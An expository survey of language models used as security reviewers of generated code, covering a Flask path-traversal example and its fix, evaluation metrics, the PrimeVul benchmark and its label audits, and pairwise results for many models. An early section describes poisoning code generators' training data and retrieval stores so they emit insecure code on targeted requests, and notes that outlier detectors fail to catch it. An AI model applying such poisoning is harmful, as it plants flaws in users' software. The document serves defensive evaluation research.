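# Language models as security reviewers of generated code and their measured accuracy

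## The review task, the tools and how accuracy is scored

A code assistant is a language model that writes code on request, sometimes by completing a line the programmer has begun and sometimes by writing whole functions from a description. Some of this code contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to break a security property, for instance by reading a private file. Security researchers classify these flaws using CWE, a standard catalogue of weakness types, and list individual published vulnerabilities in a register called CVE.

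The usual automatic check is a rule-based scanner such as Semgrep, Bandit or CodeQL. These static analysis tools examine code without running it and report code that matches written patterns or data-flow queries. A newer proposal is to have a second language model, called the model reviewer, read the code and judge whether it is vulnerable. The model that wrote the code is called the generator.

### Where insecure suggestions come from

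Most insecure suggestions arise without an attacker, because generators learn from public code that repeats the same mistakes. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) traced one such mistake across GitHub. It appears in a short code snippet from around 2010 for a file server in Node.js, a JavaScript platform. The snippet joins the path in a web request to the current folder and returns whatever file it finds there. A visitor who puts enough `../` steps in the path can get outside the folder and read any file the server process can read, a weakness known as path traversal (CWE-22). The team's automated attack worked on 1,756 projects. They also asked popular chatbots of the GPT-3.5 period for a file server, and 76 of the 80 answers were vulnerable to the same attack. When the request asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable.

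In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) cover a wider range of flaws. They and their reviewers checked by hand 1,080 samples that GPT-4o wrote using a technique in which the model criticises and revises its own code, and found 39% vulnerable. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the rates may not apply to current models. But the mechanism, habit learned from common code, does not depend on the model's age.

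An attacker can also plant the flaw. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) examines an attack on training data that pairs task descriptions with code. The attacker replaces the secure code in a few pairs with insecure code that does the same job, and leaves the descriptions unchanged. A generator trained on this data writes normal code for most requests but vulnerable code for requests that resemble the targeted ones. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of attack from a backdoor, which also needs a trigger in the prompt. Attackers can also plant insecure code in the outside stores that some assistants search for similar code before they answer. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), generators that retrieved planted snippets produced code closely resembling them. A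 poisoned suggestion is an insecure completion that results from either kind of attack. Cleaning the training data beforehand is hard. Improta tried two methods that look for outliers in a model's internal representations, and neither reliably separated poisoned samples from clean ones. Semgrep did better but still missed about four in ten poisoned samples.

That difficulty is a large part of the case for checking code after it is generated. A programmer who uses a hosted assistant cannot inspect its training data or weights, but can check each suggestion before accepting it. The check does not require knowing where a flaw came from, since a path traversal learned from a poisoned dataset can be the same lines of code as one learned from an old tutorial. Scanners already do this kind of checking, though CodeQL caught only about a third of the vulnerable GPT-4o samples. A model reviewer needs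 no rule written in advance for each flaw, and it may be able to work out what a piece of code is for. However, there is reason to doubt a model reviewer because it learned from much the same public code as the generator.

### One vulnerable function and its fix

The function below uses Flask, a Python web framework. The visitor supplies a file name, and the function should return that file from the folder `/srv/app/reports`.

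```python
BASE = "/srv/app/reports"

@app.route("/report")
def report():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
    if not path.startswith(BASE):
        abort(403)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function's security test stops one attack by checking that the path starts with the base folder. According to the documentation of Python's *os.path* module, `join` discards everything before an absolute path. If a visitor sends `/etc/passwd` (the system's list of user accounts), the joined path is therefore just `/etc/passwd`, and the function rejects it because it does not start with the base folder. But if a visitor sends `../../../etc/passwd`, the joined path is `/srv/app/reports/../../../etc/passwd`, which starts with the base folder and passes the test. When the operating system opens the file, it treats each `..` as a step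 up to the parent folder, so the visitor receives `/etc/passwd`.

The fixed version resolves the path first and tests it afterwards:

```python
@app.route("/report")
def report():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    base = os.path.realpath(BASE)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
        abort(403)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
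        return f.read()
```

Here `realpath` resolves every `..` and symbolic link, and `commonpath` compares whole folder names rather than characters. The help page for CodeQL's rule on this flaw, *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, gives as its safe example a function that normalises the path and then tests whether it starts with `/server/static/images`. Because that prefix has no slash at the end, a request for a file in `/server/static/images-private` would also pass the test if the server had such a folder. Python's documentation warns against character-by-character prefixes for this reason and recommends `commonpath`. An example that its publisher marks "GOOD" can therefore still have a smaller flaw, which matters when a study scores a reviewer against labels.

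A simple pattern rule can miss vulnerable code and flag safe code. One rule in Semgrep's public registry, *python.flask.security.secure-static-file-serve.avoid_send_file_without_path_sanitization*, matches when a function attached to a web route has a parameter called `filename` and passes it straight to Flask's `send_file`. It misses the vulnerable function above, which takes its input from `request.args` and opens the file with `open`. It also flags a function that checks `filename` properly on one line and passes it to `send_file` on the next, because the pattern covers only the call. This is one rule among many, and Semgrep can also trace data through a program, which is how Akhoundali and colleagues used it.

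A data-flow query searches for routes from the places where outside input enters a program (sources) to dangerous operations (sinks). For path traversal, the documentation of CodeQL's *Module PathInjectionQuery* describes two states for a value along such a route: not yet normalised, and normalised but unchecked. A path counts as safe only after it has been normalised and then checked. In the vulnerable function, the visitor's input reaches `open` without being normalised, so the query should report the flaw despite the early prefix test. The fixed function applies `realpath` to the value and then runs a comparison on the result. The query will raise a false alarm on this correct function unless it was written to accept that kind of comparison as a check.

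Neither tool can tell from these lines who is allowed to read the reports. The fixed function keeps visitors inside the folder but gives them any file whose name they can guess. That is fine if the folder holds press releases, but not if it holds every customer's invoices. The evidence of the program's purpose is elsewhere in the code, perhaps in neighbouring routes that all check who owns a file before opening it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, argue that scanners miss vulnerabilities of this kind because finding them requires understanding who is authorised to do what. Among the confirmed vulnerabilities at Airbnb, where both work, authorisation problems outnumbered other classes so heavily that the pair split the collection in two before sampling from it.

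The example also shows that the word "safe" is ambiguous. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each sample only for the one weakness its task was meant to provoke. By that standard, the fixed function is safe because it has no path traversal, and a reviewer that flags it for the missing ownership check is scored as wrong, even though someone running the invoice service would probably want to know about the problem.

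### Classifiers, prompted judges and agents

Model reviewers come in three forms. One is the fine-tuned classifier, a general model of code that researchers train further on functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe" until it can give each new function a score. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, trained five open models this way, ranging from 60 million to 7 billion parameters. The user sets the score above which the classifier raises an alarm, and a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The classifier bases its score only on the function's text and gives no reasons.

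A prompted judge needs no such training. Someone puts the code into a general model's prompt and asks whether it is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in one setting with two solved examples and in another with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The judge can explain its answer, which helps a programmer decide whether to believe it. But it normally returns a word instead of a score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and its flag rate (how often it answers "vulnerable", correctly or not) can change with the wording of the prompt. The two forms overlap because a general model can also be fine-tuned, as Ding and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

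The third form is an agent, a model that runs in a loop and can call tools between its steps. The one Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe has tools to read a file, list a folder and search file names by pattern. It cannot search the contents of files, so it has to infer from their names which ones to open. It gets up to 60 turns and then returns a list of findings, each with a file, a range of lines, a description of the flaw and advice on fixing it. The prompt sets a kind of threshold by telling the agent to leave out findings in which it rates its own confidence below 0.7.

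These reviewers vary as much in the code they receive as in their design. The smallest unit is a completion, the few lines an assistant has just proposed. If the completion in the running example consisted only of the `join` and the prefix test, a reviewer would have to guess that `name` comes from a stranger. The whole function would show that it does. A pull request, a set of changes submitted for approval before they enter the shared code, would also show that the route is new and what else changed with it. Only the repository, the project's entire code, contains the other routes and their ownership checks. A classifier typically works on functions, while an agent can take a pull request or a repository.

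Reviews of larger units of code are harder to score. A review of a single function gives one verdict that can be checked against a label, but a review of a repository gives a list of findings, and somebody must decide whether any of them matches the known flaw. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used another model, GPT-5.5, to decide. They gave it the findings and the original description of the vulnerability, and asked whether acting on the findings would have substantially mitigated the problem. It could answer yes, no or unknown. Any mistake it makes as judge introduces an error into the reviewer's measured accuracy.

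### Recall, false positive rate, precision and F1

A unit that receives a single verdict has four possible outcomes. The reviewer either flags a vulnerable unit (a true positive, TP) or clears it (a false negative, FN), and either flags a safe unit (a false positive, FP) or clears it (a true negative, TN). Four measures are calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

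$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of vulnerable items that the reviewer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually vulnerable. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Studies also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct.

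Recall alone is almost useless as a measure of skill. A reviewer that labels everything vulnerable has a recall of 100%, and one that flags 80% of items at random has, on average, a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 80%. A skilled reviewer's recall is higher than its false positive rate, but readers cannot check this if a study publishes only recall. F1 has a related weakness. On a test set that is half vulnerable and half safe, a reviewer that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 0.67, so a published F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set is not evidence of skill.

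Precision depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the code under review. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable, and a reviewer with 80% recall finds 80 of them. If its false positive rate is 20%, it also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 safe functions, so its precision is 80 out of 2,060, or about 4%. If the false positive rate is 0.5%, it flags about 50 safe functions and its precision rises to about 62%.

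| Reviewer, on 10,000 functions with 100 vulnerable | Flaws found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 80%, false positive rate 20% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% | 0.07 | 80% |
| Recall 80%, false positive rate 0.5% | 80 | about 50 | 62% | 0.70 | 99% |
| Flags 80% at random | 80 | 7,920 | 1% | 0.02 | 21% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 99% |

The first three reviewers have the same recall, but if a programmer needs five minutes to check each alarm, the first reviewer's alarms take about 170 hours to check and the second's about eleven. On a balanced test set, the first reviewer would look quite good, with a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.80. Plain accuracy is the least useful measure, because a reviewer that never flags anything (last row) gets 99% of the verdicts right.

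One vulnerable function in a hundred is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. Ding and colleagues' dataset, built from open-source C and C++ projects, has roughly one vulnerable function for every 32 safe ones. At that ratio, the first reviewer's precision would be 11% and the second's 83%. The safe functions in the dataset come from the same code changes as the vulnerable ones, so vulnerable functions are probably rarer in ordinary code.

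In Improta's experiment, Semgrep's precision rose from 0.30 when 5% of the training samples were poisoned to 0.80 when 20% were. Recall changed little, from 0.58 to 0.62. Part of the rise in precision came from a lower false positive rate, which the counts imply fell from about 7% to about 4%. Had that rate stayed at 7%, precision with 20% poisoned would still have been about 0.69, so most of the apparent improvement came from there being more poisoned samples to find.

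Ding and colleagues cap the false positive rate by adjusting the threshold until the reviewer flags at most 0.5% of safe functions. They then report the share of vulnerable functions it misses. On an older dataset called BigVul, the classifier CodeBERT had an accuracy of about 96% and an F1 of 0.63, but it missed 82% of the vulnerable functions under the 0.5% limit. The paper also scores reviewers on pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, and a reviewer that flags both gets no credit.

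Neither method transfers easily to agents. Nobody has a complete list of the safe places in a repository, and a finding that matches no known flaw may be a false alarm or a vulnerability that no one has reported yet. For this reason, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri do not count such findings as errors, and they state that their main measure, the discovery rate, captures recall and not precision. A security team can use their figures to estimate how many of its known flaws an agent would have caught, but not how many alarms the team would have to read. The figures rank two agents fairly only if both raise alarms at a similar rate.

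## PrimeVul: a cleaner dataset and much lower scores

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues published a test that every classifier they tried did badly on. The five open models they trained had an F1 between 63% and 68% on BigVul, the standard dataset of the time, and between 2% and 21% on a new dataset the team had built, called PrimeVul. (They give F1 as a percentage, so 68% is 0.68 on the scale used above.)

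The models tested are now outdated, so their scores do not describe current reviewers, which later studies have tested on the same data. The code repository, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), lists the two OpenAI models as early-2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The dataset and its scoring methods have stayed useful for much longer. Within three months, an evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.5 included PrimeVul, and *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) still cites it as a reason to read BigVul results cautiously.

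### Faults in the older datasets

A classifier needs thousands of labelled functions, far more than security experts can read, so researchers took their labels from version history. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a project's code, and public records often link a CVE to the commit that fixed it. BigVul contains functions from such commits in 348 C and C++ projects. It labels the old version of each function changed by a fixing commit as vulnerable. It labels the new version as safe, along with every function the commit left unchanged. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports that this gave 10,900 vulnerable functions and 177,736 safe ones.

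The method's weakness is that a fixing commit often changes other code too. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a commit to the compression library zstd that fixed a missing check on the size of an output buffer. The commit added the check to one function and calls that print debugging messages to three others, but BigVul labels all four vulnerable.

In *DiverseVul*, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how common labeling errors are by reading a random sample of functions together with their commits and CVE descriptions. Only 25% of the BigVul functions in the sample were actually vulnerable, and half were unrelated to the vulnerability. The sample held only 50 functions from BigVul and two similar datasets combined, and the published percentages are consistent with 32 BigVul functions, eight of them correctly labeled.

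Ding and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DiverseVul, reused that figure and did the same check on 50 functions from CodeXGLUE, a benchmark collection whose vulnerability data comes from an earlier dataset called Devign. Although Devign's makers had paid people to label the data, those people judged whole commits, and the makers then labelled every function in a "security" commit vulnerable. Three annotators voting by majority found that 24% of the sampled functions were vulnerable and 58% were irrelevant to security. Some of the irrelevant functions came from commits with messages like "remove ad-hoc leak checking code", which sound like security work but are not.

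These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a vulnerable function. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Croft, Babar and Kholoosi accepted 80% of the Devign labels they sampled. Unlike Ding's team, they counted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function or contained only part of a flaw. In a third audit, Risse and colleagues found that 47 of 100 functions from Devign and 39 of 100 from BigVul were vulnerable.

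The largest check so far avoids some of this by running the code. Zhang and Chen had an agent based on Claude Opus 5 rebuild the old version of each program, attack the labelled function and record what happened. The agent confirmed a defect in 40.5% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable, rejected the label for 43.4% and left the rest undecided. The original 25% therefore looks somewhat low, but even if every undecided function were vulnerable, only 57% of these labels would be right.

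Another problem is that a classifier can get a test function right from memory if the same function appears in the training set. Ding and colleagues removed differences in spacing and measured how many of the vulnerable functions in each test set had exact copies in the matching training set. The share was 18.9% for CVEfixes (another dataset built from fixing commits), 12.7% for BigVul, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for CodeXGLUE. BigVul also contained identical functions with opposite labels, because the same code was the "before" version in one commit and the "after" version in another.

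Random splitting leaks information even when no two functions are identical. A classifier can be trained on code from 2019 and tested on code from 2015, and its training data may include the fixed version of a function in the test set. Developers also tend to fix the same mistake in several places at once. Ding's team found a commit to the emulator QEMU that fixed several functions in the same way for the same CVE, and CodeXGLUE's split had divided those functions among the training, validation and test sets.

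One earlier dataset, SVEN, had accurate labels. Its makers checked each function by hand, and 94% of a sample of its vulnerable functions were labelled correctly, according to the same audit that CodeXGLUE failed. But SVEN has only 1,606 functions, half of them vulnerable, and covers nine weakness types, which is too little data to train a classifier to recognise many kinds of flaw.

### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

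Ding and colleagues wanted labels about as good as SVEN's without reading every function. They began by merging the security commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out CodeXGLUE because so many of its commits were unrelated to security.

The researchers then removed duplicates. They stripped all spaces, tabs and line breaks from each changed function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text. If a function had the same hash before and after the commit, only its layout had changed, and they discarded it. If a hash was already in the collection, they discarded the later copy.

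Two rules decided which of the remaining functions to label vulnerable:

- **OneFunc:** the function is the only one that the security commit changed.
- **NVDCheck:** the entry for the CVE in the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts describe each flaw, either names the function or names its file, in which case it must be the only function the commit changed in that file.

In the zstd commit, OneFunc would label nothing, because four functions changed. NVDCheck would label a function only if the database entry identified it. The team dropped any commit in which no function satisfied either rule. In hand checks of 50 functions per rule, 86% of OneFunc's labels and 92% of NVDCheck's were right. The team merged the two sets, removed duplicates again, and labelled the fixed versions as safe, along with all functions the same commits had not changed.

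PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects, covering 140 weakness types. The two rules that improved accuracy also reduced coverage, because both favour flaws in one place with a compact fix. A flaw that needs changes across five functions is included only if the database entry names one of them or a suitable file.

PrimeVul splits its data by commit date so that classifiers don't train on newer code than they are tested on. The oldest 80% is the training set, the next 10% the validation set and the newest 10% the test set, and functions from the same commit stay in the same set. The test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions.

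Finally, the team matched each vulnerable function with its fixed version and kept the pair if the two shared at least 80% of their text. Some functions had no match, for instance because the fix had deleted them. That left 5,480 pairs, 564 of them in the test set.

Zhang and Chen later audited PrimeVul the same way as BigVul. They confirmed a defect in 92.2% of the functions labeled vulnerable and rejected the label for 1.45%. Their definition of a defect is looser than Ding's, because it accepts any real flaw in the function, even if it is not the one in the CVE, but the gap from BigVul's 40.5% is still large. They also ran thousands of functions instead of reading 50.

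### The four pair outcomes and the Vulnerability Detection Score

A reviewer judges the two functions in a pair separately, without knowing that they belong together. There are four possible results:

| Outcome | Verdict on the vulnerable version | Verdict on the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct (P-C) | vulnerable | safe |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Both safe (P-B) | safe | safe |
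| Reversed (P-R) | safe | vulnerable |

In the Flask example above, a reviewer that flags any function that joins a visitor's input to a path would fall in the second row, because it would find the path traversal in the first version and still report it after the fix.

The four shares also give the two basic error measures for the paired set. A reviewer catches the vulnerable version in the first two rows and raises a false alarm in the second and fourth, so

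$$\text{recall} = \text{P-C} + \text{P-V} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \text{P-V} + \text{P-R}$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} = \text{P-C} - \text{P-R}.$$

The right-hand side is the net score, which is zero for any reviewer that cannot tell the two versions apart, however often it answers "vulnerable". Pair-correct alone varies among such reviewers. One that flips a coin for each function gets about 25% of pairs right by luck, while one that always gives both versions the same answer gets 0%.

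For the full test set, Ding and colleagues use the capped measure described earlier, which they call the Vulnerability Detection Score, or VD-S:

$$\text{VD-S} = \text{false negative rate, subject to false positive rate} \le r$$

The false negative rate is one minus recall. The team sets the limit $r$ on the false alarm rate at 0.5%, which allows at most 126 false alarms on this test set. A lower VD-S is better, and a classifier that assigned scores at random would get 99.5%, because it would flag only 0.5% of the vulnerable functions. The team accepts that other users may tolerate a different rate of false alarms, which would change the score.

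### Results for the trained classifiers

Ding and colleagues trained each open model twice, once on BigVul and once on PrimeVul. The last two columns below are for the models trained and tested on PrimeVul.

| Classifier and parameters | F1, trained and tested on BigVul | F1, trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | F1, trained and tested on PrimeVul | VD-S | Pair-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
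| CodeT5, 60 million | 64.93% | 5.82% | 19.70% | 89.93% | 1.06% |
| CodeBERT, 125 million | 62.88% | 4.49% | 20.86% | 88.78% | 1.77% |
| UniXcoder, 125 million | 65.46% | 1.94% | 21.43% | 89.21% | 1.60% |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 68.26% | 3.09% | 18.05% | 89.64% | 2.30% |
| CodeGen2.5, 7 billion | 67.30% | 1.91% | 19.61% | 91.51% | 3.01% |

StarCoder2 had the best F1 on BigVul, 68.26%, but it fell to 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul raised it only to 18.05%. At the 0.5% false-positive limit, the model still missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions, finding 72 of 695, and could have raised up to 126 false alarms. That detection rate is about twenty times better than chance but too low for a security team to rely on. Model size made little difference, as CodeT5 did about as well with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

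Accuracy hides all of this because safe functions far outnumber vulnerable ones. StarCoder2's accuracy on PrimeVul was 97.02%, but a reviewer that never flags anything would score 97.32%, since it would be right about all 25,216 safe functions and wrong about only the 695 vulnerable ones. None of the five classifiers reached that figure, whichever dataset they were trained on. The published accuracy and F1 imply that StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul and using its ordinary threshold, found about 85 vulnerable functions and raised about 160 false alarms. It made 772 errors in total, 77 more than a reviewer that flags nothing. Training on PrimeVul instead of BigVul lowered the accuracy of all five models but raised their F1.

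StarCoder2's drop in F1 from 68% to 3% has several causes, which the study does not separate. One is that vulnerable functions make up about 3% of PrimeVul's test set, compared with 6% of BigVul. If BigVul's test set has the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset, StarCoder2's recall there was about 71% and its false positive rate about 2%. With those rates, its F1 on PrimeVul would be about 56%, so the lower share of vulnerable functions explains only a small part of the drop.

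Wrong labels explain more of the drop in scores. Zhang and Chen trained a CodeT5 classifier on BigVul's original labels, then tested it against both those labels and their corrected ones, leaving out functions whose correct label they could not determine. Recall stayed at 83%, but precision fell from 94% to 48% and F1 from 88% to 61%. Roughly half of the functions it had seemed to flag correctly were not vulnerable and had only been changed in a security commit. The classifier had learned to recognise these functions as well as vulnerable ones.

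Another part of the drop in scores probably comes from testing models on unfamiliar code. Before PrimeVul, Chen and colleagues trained a small CodeT5 model on DiverseVul combined with older datasets. It found 42% of the vulnerable functions when they split the data at random, but 7% when the test functions came from 95 projects absent from its training. With a random split, a classifier can learn what vulnerable code looks like in the Linux kernel, for example, and then be tested on more kernel code.

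Ding's team also tried to improve UniXcoder's results by changing how it was trained. PrimeVul has so few vulnerable functions that a classifier can do well in training by labeling nearly every function safe, so the team weighted mistakes on vulnerable functions 5, 20, 30 or 40 times as heavily. The highest weight raised F1 from 21.43% to 26.28%, but VD-S stayed close to 90% at every weight. The share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions rose from 12% to nearly 23%. The model seems to have flagged functions more often without becoming much better at ranking vulnerable functions above safe ones.

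A second technique, contrastive learning, trains a model to keep its internal representations of different examples apart. The version that separated vulnerable functions from safe ones had an F1 of 24.46%. Its VD-S, which is measured under a limit on false alarms, was 90.50%, slightly worse than without contrastive training.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the pairs

To save money, Ding and colleagues tested the two OpenAI models only on the 564 test pairs, using the two prompts described earlier. The prompt with examples included one safe function and one vulnerable one, and allowed only a yes or no answer. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PrimeVul's vulnerable functions and three times as many safe ones. The last column below is calculated from the published shares.

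| Reviewer | Pair-correct | Both vulnerable | Both safe | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67% | 13.83% | 77.84% | 2.66% | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 6.21% | 4.79% | 83.51% | 5.50% | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24% | 5.32% | 90.96% | 2.48% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14% | 71.63% | 21.45% | 1.77% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% | 4.6 |
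| Random guessing | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% | −2.0 |

GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning had the best result, getting 12.94% of pairs right, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. The team concluded that its performance was no better than a random guess. That is fair as a judgement of usefulness, but GPT-4 did show a slight ability to tell the two versions apart. Its two answers usually agreed because the functions in a pair are nearly the same text, and it could get a pair right only when its answers differed. When they did differ, it was right on 73 pairs and had them the wrong way round on 47. A split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time if it could not tell the versions apart.

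GPT-4 could barely tell vulnerable code from its fixed version. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 67% of the vulnerable versions and 63% of the fixed ones.

Given the same two examples, GPT-3.5 called both versions safe in most pairs, while GPT-4 called both vulnerable. Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 even more likely to answer "safe", which Ding's team attributed to the three-to-one ratio of safe to vulnerable code in its training data.

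### Limits of the benchmark

Ding and colleagues state that PrimeVul covers only C and C++. This matters for reviewing a code assistant's output because C has its own typical flaws. In the training data of Chen and colleagues, which overlaps heavily with PrimeVul's sources, writing past the end of a buffer made up about 16% and path traversal about 1%. PrimeVul's code also comes from the histories of open-source projects, not from a generator, so the scores are at best indirect evidence about a reviewer of Python web code that a model has just written.

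Ding's team accepts that some labels are still wrong but argues that they are too few to change its conclusions, which seems right given how low the scores were. Wrong labels would matter more for a reviewer that got most pairs right, because they would account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. The audits described above checked only the vulnerable labels. A function is labeled safe if a security commit fixed it or left it unchanged, but it could still contain another flaw that nobody has reported.

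Studies that use PrimeVul may not all use the same functions. In September 2024, DLVulDet released a version with more details about each vulnerability, including the complete source file, but left out vulnerabilities whose details it could not recover. That may be why Zhang and Chen counted 6,004 vulnerable functions instead of 6,968. Splitting by date also only separates the fine-tuning data from the test data. A general model's original training may already have included the same public commits, a risk that Chen and colleagues acknowledged for their own dataset and said they could not measure.

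The most serious limit of PrimeVul is that it gives the reviewer one function at a time. Suppose a C function copies data into a buffer without checking the data's length. The function is safe only if every caller checks the length first, which the reviewer can't tell from the function's text. Ding and colleagues concede that asking for a verdict on a single function "may be asking an impossible question", even for a human, and recommend giving models more of the surrounding program.

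*VulnLLM-R* (2025), which reused PrimeVul's data, also reports that many of the samples its team read by hand lacked the context needed for a reliable judgement. Zhang and Chen note that when Risse and colleagues audited the older datasets, they judged 104 functions from BigVul and DiverseVul to be vulnerable but thought none could be identified as such from the function's own text.

If that is even roughly true of PrimeVul, some of its pairs cannot be judged from the code the reviewer is given, and the highest achievable score is unknown. Missing context cannot explain why the scores fell, though, because BigVul also presents functions on their own. One classifier reached an F1 of 68% on functions that experts could not judge from the same text, so it was probably relying on something other than the flaw.

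## Telling vulnerable code from its fixed version: recent models

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published a much wider test on pairs like PrimeVul's in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They ran 68 models under one protocol, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. Both work at the company Striga, and Cichoń is also at the University of Lodz. None of the models is Striga's.

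They tried seven models through an API on six sets of pairs, and ran the other 61, open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on one of the six. Five of the sets were already public: PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul and SecLLMHolmes. They pooled the sixth from PrimeVul, other CVE fixes and ARVO, a collection of flaws that researchers have reproduced by running the program. They drew 1,000 pairs from the pooled set. Wrong labels are less of a worry in this sample because half the pairs come from reproduced flaws. They drew 200 pairs from each public set except SecLLMHolmes, which has only 33. All the code is C or C++.

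Each model received one function at a time and had to give its verdict on the first line of its answer. It reviewed every function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

### A baseline that accounts for the flag rate

Ding and colleagues had compared GPT-4 with random guessing. Cichoń and Dmitruk use a more general baseline, a reviewer that flags every function with the same probability $p$, whatever the code is. It flags the vulnerable version with probability $p$ and clears the fixed one with probability $1-p$. The two verdicts are independent, so

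$$\text{P-C} = p(1-p) \qquad \text{P-R} = (1-p)\,p \qquad \text{P-V} = p^2 \qquad \text{P-B} = (1-p)^2$$

The correct and reversed shares are equal, so the net score is zero for every $p$. Pair-correct rises from 0% when the reviewer flags nothing to 25% at $p = 0.5$, then falls back to 0% when it flags everything. A coin toss, where $p = 0.5$, therefore has the highest pair-correct that this kind of reviewer can reach.

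F1 keeps rising with the flag rate. On a set that is half vulnerable and half fixed, this reviewer's recall is $p$ and its precision is 50%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

That gives an F1 of 0.50 for the coin, 0.62 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.67 for a reviewer that flags everything, so a reviewer with no skill can improve its F1 by flagging more code.

On PrimeVul in 2024, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 12.94% of pairs right and reversed 8.33%, for a net score of 4.6 points, where a reviewer with no skill would score zero. Its pair-correct score was still below that of random guessing, which gives different verdicts on about half of all pairs and gets half of those right, or about 25% of the total. GPT-4 gave different verdicts in only 21% of pairs, so it would have scored lower than random guessing even if every one of those verdicts had been right. On the same measure, 65 of the 68 models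 in the 2026 study do worse than random guessing, including nearly all of those that can tell the versions apart to some degree.

### Results for 68 models

The table shows the seven API models on the pooled set, ordered by net score.

| Reviewer | Pair-correct | Both vulnerable | Both safe | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
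| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.608 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.667 |

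GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but only slightly above that of a reviewer that flags everything. It flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the fixed ones. Opus 4.8 flagged 71% and 55%, and Grok 4.3 flagged 78% and 57%. All three would therefore flag a newly repaired function more often than not. False alarms are probably less common on ordinary safe code, because fixed functions usually still contain the risky operation that the flaw was in.

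The pair-correct score can mislead too. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Opus 4.8 but also reversed about six times as many, calling the vulnerable version safe and the fixed version vulnerable. Of the pairs where it gave the two versions different verdicts, Opus 4.8 got 90% right, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B.

Cichoń and Dmitruk compared how different scores ranked the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, but only +0.16 with pair-correct, and the interval around the second figure includes zero. The model with the best F1 did not have the best pair-correct on any of the six sets. A study that publishes only F1 on a balanced set therefore mostly shows how readily its models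 answer "vulnerable".

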